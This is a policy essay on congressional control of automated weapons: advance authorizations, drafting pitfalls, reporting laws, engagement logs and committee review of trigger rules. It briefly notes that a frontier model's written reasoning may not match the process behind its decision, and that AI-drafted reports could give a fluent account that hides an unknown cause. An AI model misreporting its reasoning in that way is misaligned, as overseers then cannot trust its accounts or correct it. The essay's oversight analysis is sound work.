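Another complaint is that human approval may be worthless, because a law can require a person's decision without giving that person any information the computer lacks. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 approved the shot. The committee's requirement for monitoring data would help a little, as would a second sensor or the direct link to headquarters that the Patriot crew didn't have.

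The objection about speed also applies mostly to a war already in progress, when a navy fires thousands of times and a delay before each shot adds up. The shot that begins a war is fired only once, so requiring a person to approve the first attack on a crewed ship or aircraft would add a single delay of seconds or minutes. The fleet could still intercept incoming missiles automatically while it waited.

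## Authorizing automated force in advance, with limits

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the first shot. For those cases, Congress could vote beforehand on what an automated system may fire at and for how long. The law's details would determine how much power Congress gave away. *Delegating War Powers* recounts that when Eisenhower wanted authority to use force in the Middle East in 1957, Senator William Fulbright complained that the president could use it "in a blank way, for a blank length of time, under blank conditions." Congress could specify these terms for an automated system, but the system might still misapply them.

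### What the law has to specify

Naming China as the adversary in a law authorizing force stops a president from using that law against another country. But software has to infer a ship's nationality from a silhouette, a radar signal or an identification broadcast, which a crew can fake. Pakistan's navy sails Chinese-built frigates, and a classifier could easily mistake one for a Chinese ship.

The law also needs a triggering event and someone to certify that it has occurred. If the law requires a real attack, a shot at a false detection is unauthorized. A person usually certifies the event before anyone shoots. With an automatic weapon, the engineer who set the detection threshold has in effect certified the event in advance. An official can only decide afterward whether more force should follow.

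Software can check a limit on area by comparing a position with a set of coordinates, but false satellite-navigation signals could make a boat's navigation system place it inside a zone that is actually 30 kilometers away. Congress would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the weapon, its target or the place the attack came from.

A law might allow only certain kinds of force, such as shooting down missiles but not sinking ships. The US Navy's SM-6 missile can do both, so the restriction would have to apply to the software's list of permitted targets and not just to the type of weapon.

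A limit on the amount of force is hard to apply to a group. Suppose Congress allows 60 shots in total and 40 boats share the allowance. If jamming cuts the boats off from one another, each can count only its own shots and could fire all 60, for a total of 2,400. Commanders could avoid this by giving each boat one shot in advance, but then the boat that met the attack could fire only once.

A time limit needs a starting point that each weapon can detect. If permission lasts six hours from the first shot anywhere, a boat that has lost contact cannot determine when to stop. The law itself can also expire while a weapon at sea is still armed, so engineers would need to build the expiry date into the software.

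Revoking an authorization is harder than letting it expire. The Middle East resolution of 1957 let Congress cancel it without the president's agreement, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court rejected that kind of legislative veto. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to revoke an authorization, while an expiry date takes effect without a vote.

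### Three models

Congress has passed two relevant advance authorizations, and members have repeatedly proposed a third. The Formosa Resolution, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 4* (1955), concerned the defense of Taiwan. Section 1642 of the FY2019 defense act, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, deals with attacks in cyberspace. The U.S. Senate's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2023) is the latest full version of the third, a bill members first announced in 2020.

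| | Formosa Resolution | Section 1642 | Taiwan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | None in the operative text; the preamble mentions the "Chinese Communists" | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | China, although one trigger does not name it |
| Event | "Armed attack" on Taiwan or the nearby Pescadores islands | An "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace | An attack on Taiwan's forces, a seizure of its territory, or deadly danger to its people |
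| Who decides | The president | The "National Command Authority," usually the president and defense secretary | The president, by implication |
| Area | Taiwan, the Pescadores and "related positions," with no limit on where US forces could fight | "Foreign cyberspace" | No limit on where US forces could fight |
| Force and ceiling | Whatever the president "deems necessary" | "Appropriate and proportional" action | Whatever the president finds "necessary and appropriate" |
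| Expiry | When the president reports that the area is secure | None | Five years |

None of the three includes a special procedure for Congress to revoke it.

### Formosa, 1955

Eisenhower promised more restraint than the resolution required. In his request to Congress, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Message From the President to the Congress* (1955), he said he would use the authority only in situations recognizable as parts of an attack on the main islands or "definite preliminaries" to one. Congress left that condition out of the law. The Senate also voted 83 to 3 against Senator William Langer's amendment to bar American forces from the Chinese mainland (Voteview, *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 2*). Waxman (2019) writes in *Remembering Eisenhower’s Formosa AUMF* that the resolution even contemplated the use of nuclear weapons. Congress repealed the resolution about twenty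 years later, after relations with Beijing had improved.

A machine acting under the same resolution could have started a war. The preamble declares that territories held by the Chinese government on Taiwan "are now under armed attack," and the president's authority extended to protecting "related positions" still in friendly hands. If a system had been programmed to respond to an armed attack on those positions, its condition would already have been met on the day Eisenhower signed the resolution. The resolution worked as a warning partly because a person could choose not to strike, as Eisenhower did even when China resumed shelling several years later.

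### Cyber operations

Congress passed section 1642 in August 2018 because it thought the executive branch was doing too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* reports that the lawmakers who negotiated the final text rebuked the Trump administration for "passivity." Under the section, the National Command Authority may authorize the secretary of defense to act through US Cyber Command if it finds that one of the four countries is conducting a campaign of cyberattacks, which can include attempts to influence American elections.

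President Trump loosened his own controls the same month. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 delegated authority over offensive cyber operations to the secretary of defense, as *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* explains. The military could then begin operations without White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. In 2019 Congress required the secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days of receiving such authority. After approving a plan to use it, the secretary has another 15 days to describe the planned activities and list the countries where they may take place.

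Delegated cyber authority passes from one person to another, so it is not evidence that Congress has approved automatic retaliation. A separate statute affirms that properly authorized cyber operations include those "short of hostilities." Officers can judge where that boundary lies before each operation, but software would need a definition, which Congress has never provided.

In December 2022 Congress made the list of four adversaries less important by letting the president authorize similar operations against any "foreign power" conducting a campaign against the U.S. government or critical infrastructure. Section 1642 appears to remain in force. It permits operations but does not require them, and in 2025 officials said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, according to KERO's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive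 cyberoperations against Russia*. An automatic system would carry out operations that the statute only permits, unless someone remembered to switch it off.

### MonsterMind

The best-known account of an automatic cyber counterattack comes from Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor who leaked many of its secrets. In 2014 he told Wired that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes Wired's description of software that would look for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack. Zetter (2014) reported that MonsterMind would neutralize attacks by itself and could launch retaliatory strikes, but noted that few details were available.

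All of this rests on Snowden's account. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool* described the program as still "in the works," and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the agency declined to discuss specifics. None of these reports establishes that the agency finished MonsterMind or that the program ever struck back at anyone.

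Snowden warned that an automatic counterattack could hit an innocent party. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the machine sending the hostile traffic may belong to a hospital in a third country. Blocking the traffic would do the hospital little harm, but disabling its computers could kill patients. As with missiles, the case for automatic defense does not extend to automatic retaliation.

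Section 1642 would be a weak legal basis for the program Snowden described. An official must first determine that a particular country is conducting an ongoing campaign, so the section would not authorize software to strike back at the first suspicious traffic. After such a determination about Russia, the government might argue that automatic responses to later Russian attacks were lawful. The software would still have to establish that each attack was Russian and choose a proportional response, and a mistake about either would put the response outside the authorization.

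### The Taiwan bills

Representative Ted Yoho announced the Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act in July 2020. He told a television interviewer that it would authorize the president to use force if China invaded Taiwan. The authorization would expire after five years (Taipei Times, 2020). LegiScan's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2021) lists nine Republican sponsors and no Democrats for the next House version, which died in committee. Democratic Representative Elaine Luria also called for an authorization in 2021. She argued that the president could not lawfully defend Taiwan without one, a claim that some legal scholars dispute, according to Just Security's *Unilateral Use of Force in the “National Interest”*.

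The Congressional Record (2022) shows that Senator Rick Scott tried to attach the bill to the annual defense act in 2022. He introduced it separately in February 2023, and the Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2023). More recent legislation has been more cautious. The U.S. Senate's *Taiwan Relations Reinforcement Act* (2026), a bill from a Republican and a Democrat, would require military assessments and states that it does not authorize force.

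Scott's version has a serious drafting problem for automated weapons. Its third trigger applies when Taiwan's troops, or civilians under Taiwan's jurisdiction, "have been killed or are in imminent danger of being killed." The clause does not mention China or an attack. A lawyer would infer from the rest of the bill that it refers to China, but a programmer who encoded only those words could produce a system that responded to a fatal collision between two fishing boats.

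The bill also repeats the Taiwan Relations Act's language about boycotts and embargoes but does not include them among its triggers. A blockade would therefore not trigger the authorization until it involved an armed attack, a seizure of territory or a danger to life. The killing of a Taiwanese sailor during a boarding could be enough.

### An outline for a narrower law

A law for automated forces in the western Pacific could separate interception from fire at the attacker. It might have seven provisions:

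1. Unattended systems may destroy missiles and attack drones on course to hit US forces or territory, whoever launched them. They may not fire at anything carrying people, at launch sites, or at missiles in the boost phase.
2. Two different kinds of sensors must report the attack. A shot at something that was not an attack is outside the authorization, even if both sensors reported one.
3. The president or the secretary of defense may certify that Chinese forces have attacked US forces. The regional commander may do so if neither can be reached.
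4. For six hours after certification, US forces may fire at the ships and aircraft carrying out the attack, but only in or over international waters. A person must approve the first shot at each crewed target, and each unattended weapon may fire at most four times at attackers.
5. An unattended weapon stops intercepting six hours after its own first shot unless an official renews its permission. The president may extend the wider defensive action once, for 48 hours. Any longer extension requires a vote in Congress.
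6. The president or secretary may withdraw permission at any time, and the law expires after two years. Every weapon's software carries that date.
7. Unattended systems may not open fire on any other terms. Crewed ships keep their existing right of self-defense, including their supervised automatic defenses.

The first provision names no adversary because a missile about to hit a ship is equally dangerous whoever fired it. Only the third provision names China, and it requires a person to identify the attacker. Six hours would usually give officials time to wake the president, compare sensor records and contact Beijing. The invasion fleet in the earlier example would also need about six hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, so leaders would have to decide before it landed.

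An authorization for automated force restrains a president only if Congress also forbids such force outside its terms. Section 1642 preserves the secretary's existing authority to conduct cyber operations, so it adds a permission without removing any. That prohibition would probably be the most contested provision, and a president might call it an unconstitutional limit on the commander in chief.

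### Testing the outline

Suppose 60 Chinese missiles and drones approach a destroyer and the ten uncrewed boats ahead of it at 2 a.m. Radar and infrared sensors agree, and the boats intercept what they can. At 2:10 the regional commander, unable to reach Washington, certifies the attack, and the destroyer's crew approves fire at the ships that launched it. The president extends the permission before it expires at 8:10. The law has worked roughly as intended, but any boats cut off by jamming never receive the certification, so they can only intercept. China could also send a few drones, wait six hours for the isolated boats' permission to lapse, and then launch its main attack. The Navy might lose the boats, but the crewed ships could still defend themselves.

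The requirement for a second sensor would often prevent a shot in a false alarm like the Patriot battery's in 2003, but both sensors could fail if they shared faulty software. If both failed and a boat's interceptor hit a Chinese patrol aircraft and killed its crew, Congress would not have authorized the shot, because there would have been no attack, and no official could honestly certify one.

If China fires back ten minutes later, the commander could truthfully certify a Chinese attack that an American error had provoked. An eighth provision could address this danger by requiring the official to check, before certifying an attack, whether an American system had fired first and, if it had, to try to contact the other government. Crewed ships could go on defending themselves in the meantime. The check would slow the wider response by several minutes, which seems worth accepting when a machine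 may have started the fight.

A blockade like the one in the earlier example is harder. Nothing is on course to strike American forces, so the boats hold their fire even if jamming cuts their links. But a Chinese surveillance drone might repeatedly dive toward a boat and turn away at the last moment. The boat could misclassify one of these dives as an attack and destroy the drone. That would be bad but probably manageable, since nobody would die.

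Critics could argue that this law would lead Beijing to believe it can blockade Taiwan safely. A president could still ask Congress for authority to break a blockade, and Congress could state that in the text. Blockades take days or weeks to have their full effect, which should leave enough time for a debate. But the law would do little to deter a blockade, so anyone who thinks one is China's most likely move has good reason to want a broader law.

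### Does a vote in advance help?

Supporters of advance authorization claim that it gives Congress a say before a machine fires and that it makes American threats more believable. Waxman's *The Power to Threaten War* provides the fullest support for the second claim. Waxman points out that legal scholars concentrate on the wars presidents fight, although threats that deter an enemy may matter as much. He draws on the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who argues that opposition politicians have little reason to help a president bluff, so their public support for a threat gives an adversary more reason to believe it.

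The evidence for this is disputed. Some studies question whether democracies' threats are more credible, or whether voters punish leaders who back down. Waxman also notes a shortage of historical evidence about how foreign leaders interpret maneuvers in Congress. Iraq's government, for example, was very poor at reading American politics. He concludes that the best division of war powers depends on the country's strategy and the threats it faces.

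Even if Schultz is right, the two claims support different kinds of law. A law promising to defend Taiwan by any means might impress Beijing, but it would leave most of the important choices to the president or to software. The outline above would keep more of those choices for Congress but add little threat beyond shooting down incoming missiles, which China would expect anyway. Congress could strengthen the threat with a separate authorization that only a president could activate, much as it did in 1955.

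The main objection is that presidents stretch the authority Congress gives them. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution approved measures to repel attacks on American forces and "prevent further aggression" in Southeast Asia. The Nation's *Congress Gave the President a Blank Check for War* argues that presidents used it as legal cover for the war in Vietnam and for fighting in Cambodia and Laos. An authorization for automated weapons could also remove the last chance for debate, because the weapons might fire without any further decision by the president. After a vote like Tonkin, a president still had to decide to escalate, and members of Congress could object before he did.

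Waxman observes that members of Congress may find it easier to influence a threat than a war already under way, because opposing a war can look like abandoning the troops. That favors an early debate, but he also expects members to pay less attention when fighting seems remote. The record supports both points, since the 1957 request produced two months of serious argument while the Taiwan bills have attracted little formal action.

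Whether advance authorization is an improvement depends largely on what would happen without it. If Congress would otherwise vote on each conflict as it arises, members would be giving up a real check. But if presidents will let machines fire anyway and call it self-defense, a law with strict limits gives Congress more control than no law would. In *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, the legal scholar Scott Anderson expects rivalry with major powers to push the executive branch toward a broader view of its authority, which makes the second case more likely. He recommends cooperation with Congress, including advance authorization.

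The second case is close to current practice for interception, and a narrow law would be useful there mainly for its prohibitions. The argument is much weaker for automatic fire at crewed ships, where a vote in advance would replace a decision that a president could usually still make. A two-year expiry would also require members to review how the weapons had performed. The 1957 resolution had no fixed end date and is still law.

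## Reporting, investigation and review after an automated engagement

An expiry date gives members of Congress a reason to review how automated weapons have performed, but they need the military to tell them what the weapons did. Several US laws require such reports. These laws work best when an officer ordered the operation and can describe it afterward, so they may work less well for an engagement that nobody ordered.

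Suppose that at 3 a.m. on March 1, in peacetime, an armed uncrewed US Navy boat in international waters in the western Pacific shoots down a Chinese patrol aircraft with eight people aboard. The boat's software had classified the aircraft as an attack drone. The boat's satellite link had failed the evening before, and US officials learn of the shooting six hours later from the Chinese government.

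### Does the shot require a report?

The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report within 48 hours when US forces enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, when they enter another country's territory, airspace or waters equipped for combat, or when they substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country. Only a report about actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day limit. A routine patrol in international waters fits none of these descriptions, so the president probably did not have to report sending the boat out.

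It is less clear whether the shot itself requires a report. The Obama administration argued over Libya in 2011 that force exposing few or no Americans to danger does not amount to "hostilities." The Trump administration made the same argument in 2025 about strikes on suspected drug boats. Critics reply that the War Powers Resolution contains no such exception and that the country under attack may well consider itself at war.

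In practice, a president would probably report the downing of the patrol aircraft because eight people died, as Reagan did after Flight 655. But Biden apparently did not report the first shootdowns over the Red Sea. This suggests that an automated boat that destroyed one drone a week might never appear in a war powers report, even though each of its shots would be evidence of how well its software distinguishes drones from crewed aircraft.

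The 48 hours run from the event, even if the president learns of it later. Here Washington has lost only six of those hours. If Beijing had kept quiet and the link had stayed down until March 3, the report could have been overdue before anyone in Washington knew about the event.

### What the president would write

The report must cover the circumstances, legal authority and expected duration, all of which are hard to state here. No drone was attacking, so nothing made the shot necessary. The president could cite self-defense, as most such letters do, but no commander had found a hostile act or hostile intent. The expected duration depends on whether other boats run the same software. If 39 more are on patrol, the president can call the incident closed only after someone has disarmed them or corrected the fault.

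A letter could cover all three points without identifying who approved the firing rule, sent the boat on patrol or armed it, which are the decisions Congress would most want to know about. The Resolution also requires the president to supply other information that Congress requests for its work on war and the use of forces abroad, so members could ask for the names and the boat's records. They would have to know the records existed, and a president might refuse to release some of them.

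### When do the 60 days begin?

Now suppose the two sides' automated craft exchange fire again on March 20, April 14 and May 10, each time for less than five minutes. The deadline depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | When the 60 days end |
|---|---|
| The exchanges form one conflict that began on March 1, so a report was due on March 3 | May 2 |
| Officials created a danger of imminent hostilities on March 3 by leaving the boats armed and in place, so a report was due on March 5 | May 4 |
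| Each exchange is a separate event | Never, because each is over within minutes |

Presidents have good reason to report clashes as separate events, as Reagan did in the Persian Gulf. In 1975, lawyers for the State and Defense Departments told Congress that "hostilities" need not include "irregular or infrequent violence." Under that reading, a navy could fight for a minute every week for a year without reaching the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit.

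The Resolution's wording better supports one of the first two methods, because it covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones. After March 1 everyone would know that the boats might fire again, so the quiet weeks between exchanges would count toward the 60 days, provided the danger continued. Courts have avoided such disputes, so Congress would probably have to enforce its own reading by passing a law or withholding money.

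### Notices that do not depend on the War Powers Resolution

Congress has passed narrower reporting laws, which the president cannot avoid by denying that the country is in hostilities:

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline | What the committees receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 130f | Certain lethal, capture or self-defense operations outside declared theaters of active armed conflict | 48 hours after the operation | Written notice |
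| 10 U.S.C. 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation | 48 hours after the operation | Written notice |
| FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it |
| FY2025 NDAA, section 1066 | The calendar | Every December 31 from 2025 to 2029 | Lists of autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected, exempted by waiver or are still reviewing |
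| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A waiver under the directive | 30 days after the waiver | The reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

Section 130f is the most useful provision for the boat. Shooting down the patrol aircraft looks like an operation in self-defense outside a declared theater of armed conflict. A Pentagon lawyer could object that a mistaken shot by a machine is not an "operation," but the patrol certainly was one. Congress could settle the point by stating that the duty to give notice applies whether or not a person ordered the shot. It could do so in the section on notice of sensitive military operations in the U.S. Senate's version of the FY2027 defense act.

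The cyber notice requirement in Section 395 has a gap that matters more for automatic systems. It covers offensive or defensive operations intended to affect a foreign country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry a medium or high risk of certain consequences, such as collateral effects or political retaliation, unless the secretary of defense decides to report it anyway. Officers estimate those risks before an ordinary operation. If software strikes back within a second, nobody has estimated the risks of that particular strike, and the Pentagon might conclude that it had nothing to report. A sensible reading would apply the estimate officials made when they switched the system on, but they may not have made one.

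The Senate bill has a better reporting model in a pilot program that would let private contractors break into foreign networks for Cyber Command and keep that access. The secretary would have to notify the committees within 48 hours of the start of each operation and again after it ends. Each notice would identify the target and the government employee or service member who supervised the contractor. An equivalent notice for the boat would have to name the person who last armed it.

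### What the reports on autonomous weapons reveal

The remaining laws concern the approval of weapons rather than their use. DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) quotes section 251, which lets the secretary change the directive first and brief the committees afterward. President Trump's 2026 order to rewrite the directive will lead to such a briefing once the new version takes effect. But the duty covers only the Pentagon's general policy. Section 251 does not require a briefing when an engineer lowers the confidence that a boat's software needs before it fires, because that does not change the directive.

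U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, "Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems," requires four lists, but none covers where the military has deployed a weapon or how often it has fired. The lists include only weapons subject to the directive's senior review, so they leave out Phalanx, Patriot, mines and cyber tools. They might also leave out the boat. The Pentagon could have exempted it as a supervised defense because an operator was watching it until the link failed.

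U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* added the 30-day notice of waivers and brought legal reviews into the yearly lists. It is probably the most valuable of the three laws on the directive. A notice could alert the committees that a weapon was being rushed into service, but a crisis may end before the 30 days are up.

The Pentagon's compliance is hard to judge. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that at the end of 2023 the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the directive's review, and that officials were still reluctant to discuss the matter a year later. The first yearly report was due on December 31, 2025. No public copy appears to exist, and the Congressional Research Service did not mention one when it updated its account of the reporting laws in March 2026. The committees may have received the report privately. Section 1066 requires an unclassified report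 with an optional classified annex but does not require anyone to publish it.

The Pentagon has also begun using generative AI to write its reports to Congress. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, presented this in June 2026 as a leading example of how the department was using the tools. This is fairly harmless for a list of weapons and dates, which staff can check against other records. It would be riskier for an account of why a weapon fired, because a fluent explanation could hide that nobody had established the cause.

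### The proposed incident repository

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a similar program to report, track and analyze AI incidents.

Near misses could be the most useful events to report. Accidents are too rare to reveal much about a weapon's error rate, but a system may often come close to firing at the wrong thing. Civil aviation learned a great deal from near misses after NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and controllers in 1976. A pilot knows when another plane has come too close, but if an uncrewed boat tracks an airliner, scores it just below the threshold for firing and lets it pass, no one may ever notice. To catch these cases, the boat would have to record its decisions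 not to fire, and someone would have to search those records.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* adds the actions of human operators to what the committee would have weapons record, which is the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Under the act, the records must be good enough for a review after the engagement, but only "to the maximum extent practicable," so a contractor could argue that a small, cheap boat has no room for a large recorder.

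Senate Democrats stalled the defense act in July, partly to protest a lack of information about the war with Iran. Senator Chuck Schumer complained that President Trump had not told Congress enough about the war's cost, mission and endgame, according to Legis1. The protest has delayed rules in the act that would produce more information about future wars.

### What a log has to contain

An outsider can reconstruct the shot only if the boat recorded much more than its target's position. A useful log would hold:

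- the raw sensor readings, because a stored track shows only what the software made of them
- data received from other ships, aircraft and databases
- the exact version of the software, any learned model inside it, and every threshold in force
- each change of mode, with the time and the name of the person who made it
- the state of the communications link, and any orders the boat received or missed
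- the alternatives it scored, such as "drone" at 91 percent and "aircraft" at 7 percent
- contacts at which it held fire

The inquiry into Flight 655 shows why such records matter. The ship's own data let investigators correct the crew's account of the airliner's path.

With a complete log, investigators can replay the engagement. They load the same software, feed it the same readings and check that it fires again. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or something interfered with the boat. If it does, they change one thing at a time. If the software does not fire once they restore the aircraft's missing identification signal, the shot depended on that signal being absent.

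Sending the data home may take longer than the 48 hours the law allows for a report. If the boat's sensors produce 50 megabytes a second, the last half hour before the shot fills 90 gigabytes, which would take more than eight days to send over a satellite link that carries one megabit a second. The boat could send less than a quarter of it by the deadline, so the president's report would have to rely on a short summary selected by the boat's own software. If China sank the boat, that summary might be the only data left.

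An outsider also has to trust that nobody edited the log. The boat could regularly transmit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if someone later altered it. Even a poor link could carry the hash, and it would reveal nothing about how the boat chooses its targets. However, a matching hash would not show that the sensors had been right.

### What learned models leave unexplained

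When a system follows a fixed rule, a replay fully explains why it fired. The boat fired because the object was approaching faster than 200 knots, came within ten kilometers and did not identify itself. Investigators can read the rule, and Congress can debate whether it was a good one.

A learned classifier will also repeat its result if engineers have built it to run the same way every time. Investigators can discover that the system would not have fired if the aircraft had flown a little higher, but they still will not know why altitude mattered so much. Perhaps most of the drones in the training data flew low, or altitude coincided with something else in those recordings. Investigators would need to link the log to the training data, and even then engineers might find several explanations that fit. A score of 91 percent does not explain the result either, and it may not mean that the classifier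 is right 91 times out of 100.

Human decisions are also hard to explain, and investigators cannot put a crew through the same seven minutes a thousand times with small changes, as they can with a model. But the effects of correcting a model are harder to predict. A captain who learns from a mistake can usually explain what will be different next time, whereas when the Navy retrains a classifier to correct its response to one aircraft, engineers have to test it again for errors elsewhere.

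These problems mostly concern specialized software that sorts radar tracks and images. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon did, investigators would also have the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match the process that produced the decision.

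### Germany's vote after the fact

Germany gives its parliament, the Bundestag, much more control over deployments than Congress has. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that armed deployments generally need the Bundestag's prior approval, and the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out the procedure. The government's request must describe the mission and its area, legal basis, duration and cost, as well as the maximum number of soldiers and the capabilities they will bring. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it.

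In an emergency that allows no delay, the government may deploy forces before the Bundestag approves. It must keep the Bundestag informed, ask for approval as soon as it can, and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its approval later. Congress has had no comparable power of recall since the Supreme Court rejected the legislative veto in *Chadha*.

A 2015 Constitutional Court ruling exposed a weakness in the emergency rule, which otherwise seems well suited to automated defenses. The case concerned a 2011 evacuation from Libya, in which armed German soldiers flew in and out on the same day. The court held that if an urgent deployment ends before the Bundestag can vote, the government does not have to seek approval afterward. It only has to give the Bundestag a prompt and full account. A five-minute exchange of fire would nearly always end before a vote,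 so the Bundestag would be told about it but would not vote on it.

German law is more useful at an earlier stage. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the government should have sought parliament's approval for German crews to join NATO surveillance flights over Turkey in 2003, as war began in neighboring Iraq. No German had fired, but there were concrete grounds to expect that the crews would be drawn into armed conflict. By that reasoning, placing armed uncrewed boats near a likely battle could require a parliamentary vote before any boat fires. But the Parliamentary Participation Act defines a deployment by the involvement of soldiers. German courts do not appear to have decided whether it covers a craft with nobody aboard, particularly one that has lost contact with its operators.

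The model also has limits for a country with global commitments. The required description of a mission does not include the conditions under which a weapon fires automatically. If the Bundestag used its right of recall to end a deployment, it might still be unable to reach the boats, because the recall depends on a working communications link or a timer.

### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain has no law requiring a parliamentary vote before military action. Under a convention dating from 2011, the government gives the House of Commons a chance to debate before committing troops, except in an emergency. In January 2024, British aircraft joined the American strikes on the Houthis before the Commons had debated them.

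The month before, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems had recommended in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) that Parliament be at the center of decisions about developing and using autonomous weapons. The committee thought this would depend on Parliament having enough information and being able to anticipate problems instead of reacting to them. It accepted that some details must stay secret but warned the government against using secrecy to avoid accountability. It also urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since Parliament would struggle to oversee them without one.

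In its February 2024 reply, the government restated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons and that political control of nuclear weapons would remain human. It refused to adopt an official definition of fully autonomous weapons and did not create a new right for Parliament to approve or inspect them. Without a definition, members have no agreed test of whether ministers have kept their promise not to build such weapons.

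Most later changes have taken place inside the Ministry of Defence. In November 2024 it published JSP 936, a directive on making military AI dependable, which sets out how projects should assess risks and who is responsible for them. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a digital "targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. JSP 936 should result in documents that would be useful to a committee, but British oversight still depends largely on whether ministers choose to share them.

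### Two black boxes

Ashley Deeks explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why ordinary oversight works poorly here. National security agencies already operate out of public view, and the AI systems they use are hard to understand even for people with access to them. Deeks worries that officials could become unable to give reasons for what they do, and that Congress and the courts could become unable to judge whether those reasons are lawful.

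If a public report revealed that the boat fires only at objects approaching faster than 200 knots, an attacker could avoid its fire by flying at 190. Some of the log must therefore be classified. The identity of the official who approved the patrol and the number of mistaken shots usually need not be, but both can easily end up in a classified annex.

Members of the armed services committees can see secret documents, but few have staff who could examine a classifier's test results and notice what was missing. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since built up its own science and technology team, which the committees could use, and they could also hire cleared specialists from universities and national laboratories. Adding this expertise seems to be the cheapest improvement available, since a dozen engineers would cost a trivial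 share of a $1 trillion defense budget.

Better staff would not make the review any earlier. In the model of two forces answering each other's fire, ten exchanges took five minutes, while the first notice to Congress may arrive 48 hours after the first shot, when the committees would already have a war to review. Reports after an engagement can improve the next version of a weapon and identify the people responsible for the last one, and they might deter careless approvals, but they come too late to stop the exchange itself.

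### Letting committees see the rules first

For that, committees would have to review a weapon before the military deploys it. Congress could require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees a classified file, perhaps 30 days before it deploys any persistent system able to fire without approval. The file would contain the exact trigger rule, the test results, what the system does when it loses contact, and the names of the officials who can arm or recall it. The Pentagon would have to send an update whenever any of these changed. The deployment could go ahead unless Congress passed a law against it.

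Test results would need careful reading. Suppose the Navy reports that the boats' software handled 5,000 realistic encounters without a mistaken shot. With 95 percent confidence, this shows only that the error rate is below about one in 1,700 encounters. If 40 boats each met 20 foreign craft a day, a rate that high would mean a mistaken shot roughly every two days. A staff member who knew to ask for the number of encounters could raise this before the boats left port. The committee might then let the boats patrol with automatic fire switched off until they had a longer record.

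Reading the trigger rule could uncover mistakes that testing misses. A lawyer might see that a rule written for an invasion would also apply to customs inspections, and a member might ask what the boats would do if peace talks began while their links were down. Neither would need to know much about software. The yearly lists under section 1066 would not prompt such questions, because they give the committees a weapon's name and approval date but not its instructions.

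A president would probably object that trigger rules are operational orders, which belong to the commander in chief. That objection is stronger against a committee veto than against a duty to inform, which presidents have accepted for covert and cyber operations. Leaks are a more serious concern, since an adversary who obtained the rule could act just short of triggering it or set it off on purpose. Congress could limit access to a few members and cleared staff, but then fewer people could spot a mistake. In a real emergency, the Pentagon could send the file within 48 hours of deployment instead of beforehand, although a second look would be most valuable in a crisis.

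Committee members may not want to receive the file, because if they read the rule and raise no objection, they will find it harder to blame the president when a boat sinks the wrong ship. The president could also cite their silence as approval. The law should therefore state, as the War Powers Resolution does for spending bills, that receiving the file does not count as authorization.
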